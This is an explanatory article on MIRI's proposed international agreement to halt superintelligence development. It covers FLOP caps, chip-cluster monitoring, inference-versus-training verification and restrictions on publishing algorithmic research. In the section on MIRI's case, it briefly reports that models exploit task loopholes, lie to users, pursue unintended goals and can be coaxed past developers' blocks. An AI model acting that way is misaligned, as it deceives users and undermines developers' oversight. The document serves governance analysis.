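# MIRI's proposals to restrict publication of AI capabilities research

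## MIRI and the documents that make up the proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. In 2025 its staff proposed that governments restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, and forbid researchers from sharing the most dangerous work. This is part of a larger plan for an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to hold off artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most of the plan deals with hardware. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres and cap the size of training runs. The plan also restricts research because a good enough new method could let someone build dangerous AI without exceeding the cap.

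MIRI's leaders have come to think that ASI built with anything like present methods would very likely wipe out humanity, and that nobody will learn how to prevent this in time unless the race to build ASI stops.

### MIRI's history and its own publication policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Malo Bourgon (2024), MIRI's chief executive, recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky then decided this was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what is now called the alignment problem, which is how to make a powerful AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in the risks from such systems. In 2013 it moved to mathematical research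 on how an ideal reasoner would work, and in 2017 it started a more engineering-heavy programme to look for new foundations for AI that people could understand and steer.

With that programme, MIRI also limited its own publishing. MIRI's *2018 Update* (November 2018), which Nate Soares signed on behalf of the staff, announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

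The first of Soares's reasons reappears in the 2025 proposal. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what intelligence and goals are, and he thought that clearer ideas might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a computer's calculations and makes them more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery of that kind would be safe to share with everyone. Probability theory cannot sort cat pictures by itself, yet it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares saw no reliable way to tell beforehand which kind of insight MIRI would find, so he concluded that it should release its work slowly, perhaps after very long delays.

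MIRI's researchers also had a psychological reason. They reported flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats where everyone knew nothing would get out. Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He likened the work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

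He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and show donors what they were funding, and he expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He still judged that the policy would speed up the research overall. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction its reporters had yet seen to the question of how open researchers should be about dangerous work.

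The policy had exceptions from early on. In *What I'll Be Doing at MIRI*, Evan Hubinger, who joined as a researcher, explained that he and MIRI had agreed his own work would stay public by default, because he thought collaboration with other researchers depended on it. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main programme had "largely failed". He could not say whether the fault lay with MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He did not name secrecy as a cause, and outsiders have little evidence for judging whether it contributed, because the work stayed private. Most of MIRI's other research was still nondisclosed by default at that point, although the institute published some of it.

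MIRI does not seem to have ever formally ended the policy, but it has come to matter less. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee described closed-by-default research as a stance adopted "years ago" out of fear of speeding up ASI. The employee also pointed to the institute's recent output, which consists largely of policy papers and a popular book and is useful only if people read it.

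In 2018 MIRI decided whether to publish its own results, most of them about alignment, and could make an exception whenever it liked. The 2025 proposal would instead have governments make that decision for everyone.

### The turn to policy

MIRI began to shift its focus in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. Bourgon explains that technical work had come to seem less hopeful, partly because alignment research was going slowly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which made it more plausible that someone could build a catastrophic system with few further advances in method. Political action, meanwhile, had come to seem slightly more hopeful. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon also attended a US Senate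 forum at which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

MIRI's new first objective was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) made public communication and policy change the top priority. Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. A colleague added a dissenting note to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's real advantage lay in research and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more good than public campaigning. According to MIRI's *Research* page, alignment research is now a fairly small part of the institute's work.

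MIRI's Technical Governance Team does the detailed policy work. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists the team's aims as international coordination, security at AI companies, the ability to shut down dangerous development, and better regulation. The team writes papers on questions such as how an inspector could tell what a data centre's chips are doing, and sends comments to US agencies on their draft rules. It wrote the research agenda and the draft agreement.

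### How AI models are made and how methods spread

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on particular tasks, rewarding the answers they want. No engineer writes the resulting behaviour line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that training sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and that nobody can adjust them by hand to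 give a model a chosen goal.

The model's quality depends on computing, data and algorithms. People measure computing in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 of these operations a second. One chip would need well over a century to train the model, so developers run thousands of them in parallel.

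Algorithms here are the methods for arranging the network, updating the weights, and spreading the work over many chips. If a new method halves the FLOP needed to reach some level of ability, a laboratory can reach that level with half the chips, or use all its chips and go beyond it. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Because of it, a fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year, which is a problem for any rule that sets its limit in FLOP.

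Many of these methods are public. Machine-learning researchers routinely post their papers as preprints, before peer review, on arXiv, a free online archive. Axios described this as normal practice in 2018. Many papers then go through peer review at a large annual conference, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning. Researchers often release their code too, and sometimes the trained weights, which anyone can then download, run and train further. Companies also keep some methods unpublished, and one that gives its owner an advantage is called an algorithmic secret.

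A published method can travel much further than a chip. Someone has to manufacture each chip, ship it and supply it with power, and the supply chain is narrow: MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only ASML makes. A government that wants to count chips knows where to start. A method may fit into a few pages or a few hundred lines of code. Any number of people can use it at once, on chips they already own, and its author cannot take it back. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, reached the world in this way. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. (A paper doesn't supply the chips, of course. A reader with no computing can do little with a method for training large models.)

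### The documents

The first document is a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which MIRI (2025) announced on 1 May 2025. It describes where AI development might lead and lists about 400 questions for other researchers, ranging from technical to institutional, with a strong opinion about which matter most. The Technical Governance Team wrote the agenda, but the institute shares that opinion, as MIRI presents the agenda on its research page as "our view of the strategic landscape".

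Barnett and Scher organise their questions around four scenarios. In *Off Switch and Halt*, the one they favour, countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them to impose a Halt, a global moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades. In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI first and to control it worldwide. *Light-Touch* resembles the present, with companies making most of the decisions. In *Threat of Sabotage*, countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Barnett and Scher judge the risk of losing control of AI to be low in *Off Switch and Halt*, moderate in *Threat of Sabotage* and high in the other two.

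In 2026, MIRI published a plain-language version of the agenda, titled *Summary*. The *Summary* lists restrictions on publishing algorithmic improvements that could let someone develop superintelligence with far less computing power as one way to enforce a halt, along with monitoring chips and steering key researchers toward safer work.

The second document is a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues that the world needs a long global ban on advanced AI development. The online supplement restates this position in *Shut It Down*, its page for chapter 13, and also contains a draft treaty. In MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that members of Congress, among others, had asked them what legislation would help, and that the Technical Governance Team had prepared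 a preliminary answer. They present the text as an illustration and say that they are neither policymakers nor "well-versed in international law". Aaron Scher had already presented the idea in a talk on 27 August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which he described as work in progress that might change.

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published the third document, the draft agreement, on 18 November 2025. The treaty in the supplement had relied on a highly centralised international authority. The November draft leaves much more of the checking to the United States and China, which would use their own intelligence services, while the international body would help states coordinate. The report is more than fifty pages long with its appendices and includes the full text of fifteen articles, with notes on historical precedents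 such as nuclear arms treaties. Article VIII restricts research, and Article IX sets out how to check that people obey the restrictions.

The draft has no legal force, and its authors call it an example. They concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist, and they suggest a series of smaller steps by which the two powers might reach such an agreement. Writing in November 2025, they said they believed the agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off ASI "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

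In July 2026, a 16-page version of the paper (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), much shorter than the original, appeared under the same title in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Its abstract still includes the line about implementation "today". In May, MIRI had published an article-by-article summary of the agreement, which is the easiest introduction for readers who don't want to read a treaty.

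When MIRI announced the draft agreement in 2025, it described the work as ongoing and invited readers to help improve it. The posts that MIRI's team published up to 9 September 2026 do not include a revised agreement. They deal mainly with problems the draft left open, such as how to catch people who secretly train a model on chips scattered across many places, and whether limiting the connections between chips could prevent training. The November 2025 draft therefore remains the most detailed statement of what MIRI's team wants.

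## MIRI's case: why limits on chips and weights would not be enough

MIRI's argument for restricting research starts from its view that ASI built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Scher and colleagues summarize the reasons in the draft agreement but don't try to defend them in full.

Developers cannot tell from a model's weights why it made a particular choice, or how it will behave in situations unlike its training. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and those goals may not be the ones developers wanted. Users can still coax models into giving answers that developers try to block, and models sometimes exploit loopholes in a task or lie to users. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that developers are failing at problems much easier than controlling an ASI. An ASI with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, perhaps to stop them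 from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't depend on human survival. The hardest alignment problems would probably appear only once systems were too powerful for anyone to recover from a mistake.

The case for a halt needs much less certainty than Yudkowsky and Soares have. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, since governments already have strict rules, such as those for nuclear power, to guard against dangers that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million will probably not be persuaded by the rest of MIRI's case. For everyone else, the next question is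 whether governments could prevent ASI by controlling chips alone.

### The limits on training and chips

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities. They settled on FLOP, the number of operations used in training, because a developer can estimate it in advance, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

The draft agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the international agency that would administer the agreement. The report includes the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and the agency's staff get supervised access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the site, and training can't begin until both have approved it in writing. During training, the agency can ask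 for copies of the model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need approval. The agency can also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the upper limit.

These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the rule would have prohibited it. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly to allow for better algorithms and partly because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be. In his August 2025 talk, Scher compared the situation to driving toward a cliff edge in fog.

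A limit on training is of little use unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft defines a covered chip cluster as any set of chips, in one place or joined by fast connections, with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Each country would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all such clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

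Governments would not have to own the chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, with monitoring added. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

Large clusters are easy to find. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with 100,000 of them uses as much power as a city, and its power lines show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. The team is unsure about centres with 1,000 and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments could look for smaller clusters through sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and tips from whistleblowers. But the records are incomplete. The same team estimates that smugglers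 have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The draft's treaty text requires monitoring of all clusters to start within 120 days, but an appendix allows up to two years for the smallest. Under the appendix, monitoring would start on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. This timetable seems more realistic, given how hard small clusters are to find, but it leaves a gap. A cluster of 100 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 117 days, so someone with a slightly smaller cluster could break the limit before the authorities had registered it.

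Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory through packaging, assembly and sale until their installation in a declared facility. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Scher thinks this is feasible because about three plants make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, though he called that number speculative. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy chips or the machines that make them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects those countries' stocks to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete.

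The agreement lets people keep running existing models, which is called inference, so inspectors would also have to be able to tell inference from training. One method would be to require slow connections between groups of chips. In a typical large training run, each group works through a different batch of data, and after every step the groups exchange their updates to the weights, which takes a lot of bandwidth. Groups that are only answering users' questions have little to send one another. Slow connections would therefore make a large training run very inefficient but have almost no effect on inference.

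Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power and heat, or rerun a sample of the declared work elsewhere to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Scher described this kind of verification as early-stage research. He also asked whether limits on bandwidth would still work if people got better at training models across many separate clusters. So even the checks on hardware depend partly on algorithms staying as they are.

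### Why sixteen chips, and why the book says eight

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is based on how much training someone could do without being monitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a developer needs approval, and about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. They call a two-year run "somewhat impractical".

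Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter limit in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000. They see no point in working out exactly how large a data centre can be before it gets dangerous, because they think everyone dies if the limit is too high, whereas a limit that is too low only stops a few people from pursuing interesting projects.

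*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the treaty in the supplement, acknowledges in a footnote that its limit of 16 chips is twice what *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives as clearly safe, but says 16 is probably still safe "for some time yet". Scher also used eight in his talk. In November, Scher and colleagues chose 16 but mentioned eight as a possible revision. They didn't go lower because smaller clusters are harder to find. With eight chips, the illegal run would take four years instead of two.

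### Why the draft leaves released weights alone

Developers have already released the weights of many capable models, and copies exist all over the world. The draft agreement doesn't try to recall them. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using these models, but feasible to stop them from changing the models substantially through further training. The draft therefore limits post-training (training a finished model further) to 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Someone with a copy of DeepSeek-R1 could keep running it and adapt it a little, but could not start a large new training run from it.

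On small clusters, though, the shortage of chips would do little to enforce this rule. If 16 H100s take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, they take about 73 days to reach 10^23. A person with 16 unmonitored chips and a downloaded model could break the limit in about that time, so compliance would depend on that person's respect for the law or fear of getting caught.

Leaving the weights alone also assumes that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to the creation of ASI just by being run. If a model could do a large part of AI research, inspectors would need to know what people were asking it to do, which is harder to check and more intrusive than distinguishing training from inference. This is one of the team's reasons for wanting to stop early. The regime also becomes less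 adequate each time developers release a model that is better at research.

Researchers can also learn from the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that even if governments banned new language models and large data centres, people could still study the inner workings of existing models. They might learn something about how intelligence works and use it to invent algorithms efficient enough to escape monitoring.

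### Steady gains in efficiency

Because algorithms keep improving, a cap on FLOP is not enough by itself. Scher said in his talk that if governments banned only large-scale computing or only research, the other would continue and AI would keep improving. Scher and colleagues describe three ways research could defeat the limits on chips, beginning with ordinary, gradual progress.

MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the FLOP needed to train a language model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that estimate is about right, the two-year barrier shrinks quickly.

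The two-year figure assumes 50% utilization, because chips in real training runs spend time waiting for data and for one another and so never reach full speed. At full speed, an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilization do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so 10^24 operations take about 63 million seconds, or 731 days.

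If the FLOP needed falls threefold each year, then after *t* years the same 16 chips can match the original result in 731/3^*t* days. The table also shows the time for a single H100, which today would need 32 years.

| Years of progress at 3x a year | FLOP needed to match today's 10^24 run | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 731 days | 32 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 244 days | 10.7 years |
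| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 433 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 144 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 48 days |

After two years of progress, the illegal two-year project takes 81 days, and after four years it takes nine. A little over two months later, it needs less than 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could train a model as good as the ones the agreement was meant to prevent without asking for approval, hiding any chips or exceeding any limit on FLOP.

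The example assumes FP8 and 50% utilization, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". At 25% utilization, all the times in the table would double. The example also assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. If some of the gains appear only at very large scale, the owner of 16 chips benefits less.

It also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under the agreement. The past rate comes from years in which AI companies had more chips each year to experiment with, and the agreement would end that growth. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks research in countries outside the agreement could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing, but that this would take "many years" for a country with few chips. That suggests limits on chips would slow research somewhat even without a research ban.

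The owner of the 16 chips also has to know about the new methods. If a company discovers a way to train models with a third of the FLOP, outsiders with small clusters can't use it until the company publishes it. So publication matters to MIRI's argument even when the original research takes place in a monitored data centre.

Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improve, and the draft allows for this. The head of the Coalition Technical Body can change the FLOP limits or the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts for 30 days unless the United States and China agree to keep it.

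But to give the same protection, the cluster limit would have to fall by two-thirds each year, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments already find it hard to locate clusters of fewer than 100 H100-equivalents. The book's stricter limit of eight doesn't help much, since at this rate better algorithms would make up the difference in less than eight months.

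Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and say it is "certainly not morally desirable". Based on the arithmetic, I think this is MIRI's best reason for restricting research, because slower progress would only delay the problem.

### Sudden jumps

Progress is sometimes much faster than average. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size would cut the two-year run on 16 H100s to about 101 days. If the jump came after two years of steady gains, the run would take 11 days.

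Scher and colleagues worry about jumps mainly because there might be little warning. The Coalition Technical Body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly to track how capable a model can be for a given amount of compute. If progress were gradual, these tests would show the limits becoming too loose, and governments would have time to tighten them. After a jump, governments might not learn that the limits were too loose until someone had already trained a model that showed it.

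MIRI is especially concerned about methods that get much more capability out of inference or small amounts of further training. OpenAI's o-series models, which improve their answers by reasoning at length first, were an early sign that developers could make models more capable without simply enlarging the original training run. A method like this might also work on weights that people have already downloaded. It would then make thousands of existing copies more capable at once, and the cap on new training runs would not prevent this.

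In *Why a research ban?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the 2017 paper describing the transformer made it practical to train useful AI on specialized commercial chips. They fear that another paper could make it practical to train powerful AI on hardware that ordinary consumers own. Measures to prevent ASI would then have to become much more onerous, and they would fail sooner. Nobody knows how many breakthroughs are left before AI systems can build smarter ones by themselves, but Yudkowsky and Soares say it could be one or five.

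The history shows that a single public paper can change the direction of the field. It is weaker evidence that one paper could put dangerous AI on a home computer. A new method would have to be 16 times as efficient to let one H100 do in two years what 16 can do today. That is more than twice the gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer, and an H100 is a $30,000 data-centre chip, not home hardware. A single jump is therefore less likely to defeat the limits than a jump combined with several years of steady progress. Two years of progress at the usual rate, combined with an advance as large as the transformer, would make training about 65 times as efficient.

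MIRI does not expect a ban to stop all research. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can keep scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through underground networks. They guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. They give no evidence for that number, but the argument can hold even if a ban is much less effective. If, for illustration, a ban reduced the yearly gain from 3x to 1.5x, matching today's 10^24 FLOP training run would require more than 10^22 FLOP for about 11 years, instead of a little over four. That would be a substantial delay, but shorter than the decades that a halt might need to last.

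### New kinds of AI

The last possibility is that someone builds powerful AI without deep learning, the method of training large neural networks used for all the leading models. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired systems, programs that improve through a process like evolution, and the older approach of writing down rules for reasoning. They think a successful alternative would probably need far less computing power. If it ran on a few ordinary computers, monitoring AI chips would not reveal it.

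MIRI's evidence that better algorithms exist is that people learn from much less data than AI models do. This is a reasonable argument that deep learning is not the most efficient way to learn, but we can't infer from it whether anyone is close to finding a better one, and an algorithm that needs less data may not need less computing power. So there is less evidence for this danger than for steady progress, which researchers have measured, or for sudden jumps, which have happened before. But limits on chips would protect least against this danger, and a handful of researchers with ordinary computers would be hard to monitor.

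### Could stricter rules on chips replace a research ban?

Scher and colleagues considered having governments instead destroy the existing AI chips and shut down the factories that make them. While the chips exist, a country that broke the agreement might be able to move quickly. Without them, it might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, which would give others much longer to intervene.

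MIRI decided against destroying the chips because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use, and because it believes governments can monitor the chips well enough. It admits that this may not be the best balance. Even if the chips were destroyed, research would still need to be restricted. Destroying them would cause a long delay only if a country still needed many advanced chips to build ASI, and better algorithms could reduce the number needed.

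Research on hardware creates a similar problem. Chips get substantially more efficient each year, and a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, which makes it easier to hide. A simpler way of making chips could let someone build a factory beyond the few that inspectors watch. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research on chips as well as on algorithms.

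They acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and Scher and colleagues repeat this in the 2026 conference version. They call their argument mainly descriptive, since it is about what governments would have to do to prevent ASI. Someone could accept it and still decide that those measures were not worth taking.

They hope the restrictions would do almost no damage to other fields, but concede that the rules might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Their own argument makes a narrow rule difficult. To stop only the next breakthrough like the transformer, a government might need to restrict just a few papers, if it could recognize them in time. But gradual progress comes from many smaller improvements, so slowing it would require restricting a good deal of everyday machine-learning research.

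## What the draft rules would forbid researchers to do and publish

MIRI's position on research moved from open questions in May 2025 to a proposed legal ban in September and a narrower version of that ban in November.

### From open questions to legal text

In the May agenda, Barnett and Scher note that companies increasingly keep their algorithmic methods secret for commercial reasons. They think governments and developers may still need to restrict what people can publish, especially when a method is high-risk, and to protect unpublished methods from theft. They suspect that securing algorithmic secrets gets less attention than securing model weights.

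They raise questions rather than propose a rule. They ask which secrets most need protection, and suggest measuring a secret's importance by how much computing it saves. They also ask what existing law does to stop corporate espionage, how much secure workplaces slow research down, and whether anyone can limit the spread of a leaked secret.

Barnett and Scher separately ask how to keep the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI high, including how to discourage research on algorithmic progress and distributed training. They mention rules, funding and social norms. Funding and norms could work without a legal ban. If grant agencies stopped paying for research on cheaper training, academics could still do it legally, but fewer would. Barnett and Scher also ask whether blocking access to chips would speed up algorithmic progress, presumably because people short of chips have more reason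 to look for efficient methods.

By September the proposal was a legal ban on publishing new algorithms. Under the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, police and intelligence agencies would deal with the few people who defied the ban. The ban is in *Article VIII* of the supplement's treaty and applies to improvements in "methods used to create frontier models". *Article II* defines these methods to include network design, procedures for updating weights, the selection and generation of training data, and ways of dividing work among chips.

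The November draft agreement keeps the article's number and much of its structure, but covers less.

| Subject | Treaty in the book's supplement | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement that raises capabilities or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements that "significantly" raise general-purpose systems' capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically" cut the computing needed |
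| Distributed training | All distributed methods, and methods optimized for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities, or that are optimized to evade the FLOP limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification |
| Chips | Advances in fabrication, and better or more efficient AI chips | The same |
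| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities |

Under the supplement's treaty, a method that only made an existing chatbot cheaper to run would count as Restricted Research. Read literally, the treaty would also restrict a paper on a new rule-based system for scheduling trains, since such a system is AI but not machine learning. Neither would clearly count under the November text.

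### The four listed kinds of research

Article VIII of the draft agreement covers "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". It lists four kinds of Restricted Research after the word "includes", so there may be others.

The draft agreement's item on training methods covers improvements in training general-purpose AI systems. An improvement counts if it would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing required. Scher and colleagues give no number for "significantly" or "dramatically". The draft also leaves unclear whether better training data counts. The November text keeps the supplement's definition of methods used to create frontier models, which includes data, but the phrase no longer appears in Article VIII or any other operative article. A researcher who published an unusually good set of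 training problems would therefore have to guess whether it counted as an improved training method.

The item on distributed training covers methods for training one model across many separate sites. A method that worked over slow connections would weaken the bandwidth limits meant to separate training from inference and let people spread a run over clusters too small to find easily. MIRI reports that its researcher Robi Rahman simulated such training in 2026 using results from published experiments. Rahman found that someone with less than $4 billion of hardware, divided into groups too small to require monitoring, could exceed 10^26 FLOP. That is 100 times the draft agreement's upper limit, and smaller runs would cost less. The draft already prohibits such a run, but governments might not notice it.

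One of the remaining two items covers advances in fabricating AI-relevant chips or their components, and the other covers the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Neither contains a word like "dramatically", so on their own they would restrict a 2% improvement in an AI chip, while a 2% improvement in a training method would probably be allowed. The article's opening sentence requires that the work materially advance toward ASI, and an engineer could argue that such a small gain does not, but the commentary describes the ban on better chip designs without any such limit.

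Article VIII exempts research on specific applications as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Under the draft, governments should permit and encourage this work.

The exemption depends on what a method can do, which may not be obvious from the problem researchers designed it to solve. Google's researchers presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages. An official reading that paper would have had to recognize that the method could also be used to train general-purpose systems.

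### What Controlled and Banned mean

The four items determine only which research is Restricted. The Coalition Technical Body's Research Controls division would classify each Restricted activity as either Controlled or Banned, and the draft has no initial list for either class.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes Controlled work as legitimate work that resembles prohibited work. Researchers could continue it, but their government would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review.

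A government that joined the agreement could not conduct Banned Research and would have to prevent everyone in its jurisdiction from conducting it. Under Paragraph 4, governments also must not "assist, encourage, or share" such research. It lists funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and helping people collaborate.

The draft rules would restrict institutions and other people as well as the person who has the idea. A public university could not host the project or let a professor supervise a student working on it. A state-funded archive could not post the paper, and a lecturer at a state university could not teach the result.

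Paragraph 4, however, is addressed to governments. Read literally, it prohibits a government from publishing Banned Research but does not require it to stop a private journal from doing so. The duty to control private parties comes from the previous paragraph, which requires governments to prevent people from conducting the research. Scher and colleagues clearly intend the broader meaning. They explain that the long list is meant to hold every country responsible when a project crosses borders, for instance when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They also suggest that governments could begin with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A final treaty would need to state explicitly that governments must restrict private publication.

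The rules for publishing Controlled Research are less developed. Article VIII requires the work to be available for review but does not require authors to wait for permission. In his 2026 paper, Scher considers two stricter rules, which would require high-risk organizations and researchers to register their plans with the authorities before starting and to submit their results before publishing them. He thinks this screening would be much faster than the ethics review that US universities require for research on people, because software could do much of it. Computer scientists who now develop their code in public repositories would have to stop doing so for work in high-risk categories.

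Registration would mainly catch people who were about to break the rules by accident. It would also make deliberate violations harder to excuse, because anyone caught doing unregistered work would have bypassed the process. Scher acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to. A reviewer could approve a plan in good faith, and it could still produce a Banned result a year later.

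The draft also has no cut-off date for research, so it is unclear how the rules would apply to algorithmic secrets that companies already hold. Suppose that in 2024 a company found a way to halve its training costs and never published it. The research was legal at the time, but publishing the method after the agreement took effect would give everyone else the kind of improvement that Article VIII is meant to prevent.

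### Who would draw the line

Every country that joined would send a representative to the Research Controls division. The division would interpret the categories and answer questions from governments, organizations and individual researchers. It could also change the definition of Restricted Research, or move work between the Controlled and Banned classes, as conditions changed. The draft sets no voting rule for the division and no deadline for answering a researcher. Someone who thinks the division is wrong would have no appeal, since only governments can use the agreement's dispute procedure.

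In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the Coalition Technical Body, could change the boundaries of Restricted Research for 30 days, as with the FLOP limits. The Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, would have to approve any longer change. The council decides by consensus, so either country could let an emergency restriction lapse by refusing to approve it. Each could also veto any of the Coalition Technical Body's other decisions. Other countries would have seats in the division, but no veto unless they joined the council.

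If a laboratory announced a method that cut training costs by 90%, the Director-General could ban further work and publication on it that same day. The ban would end after a month if either of the two powers thought the method was harmless or wanted its own companies to use it.

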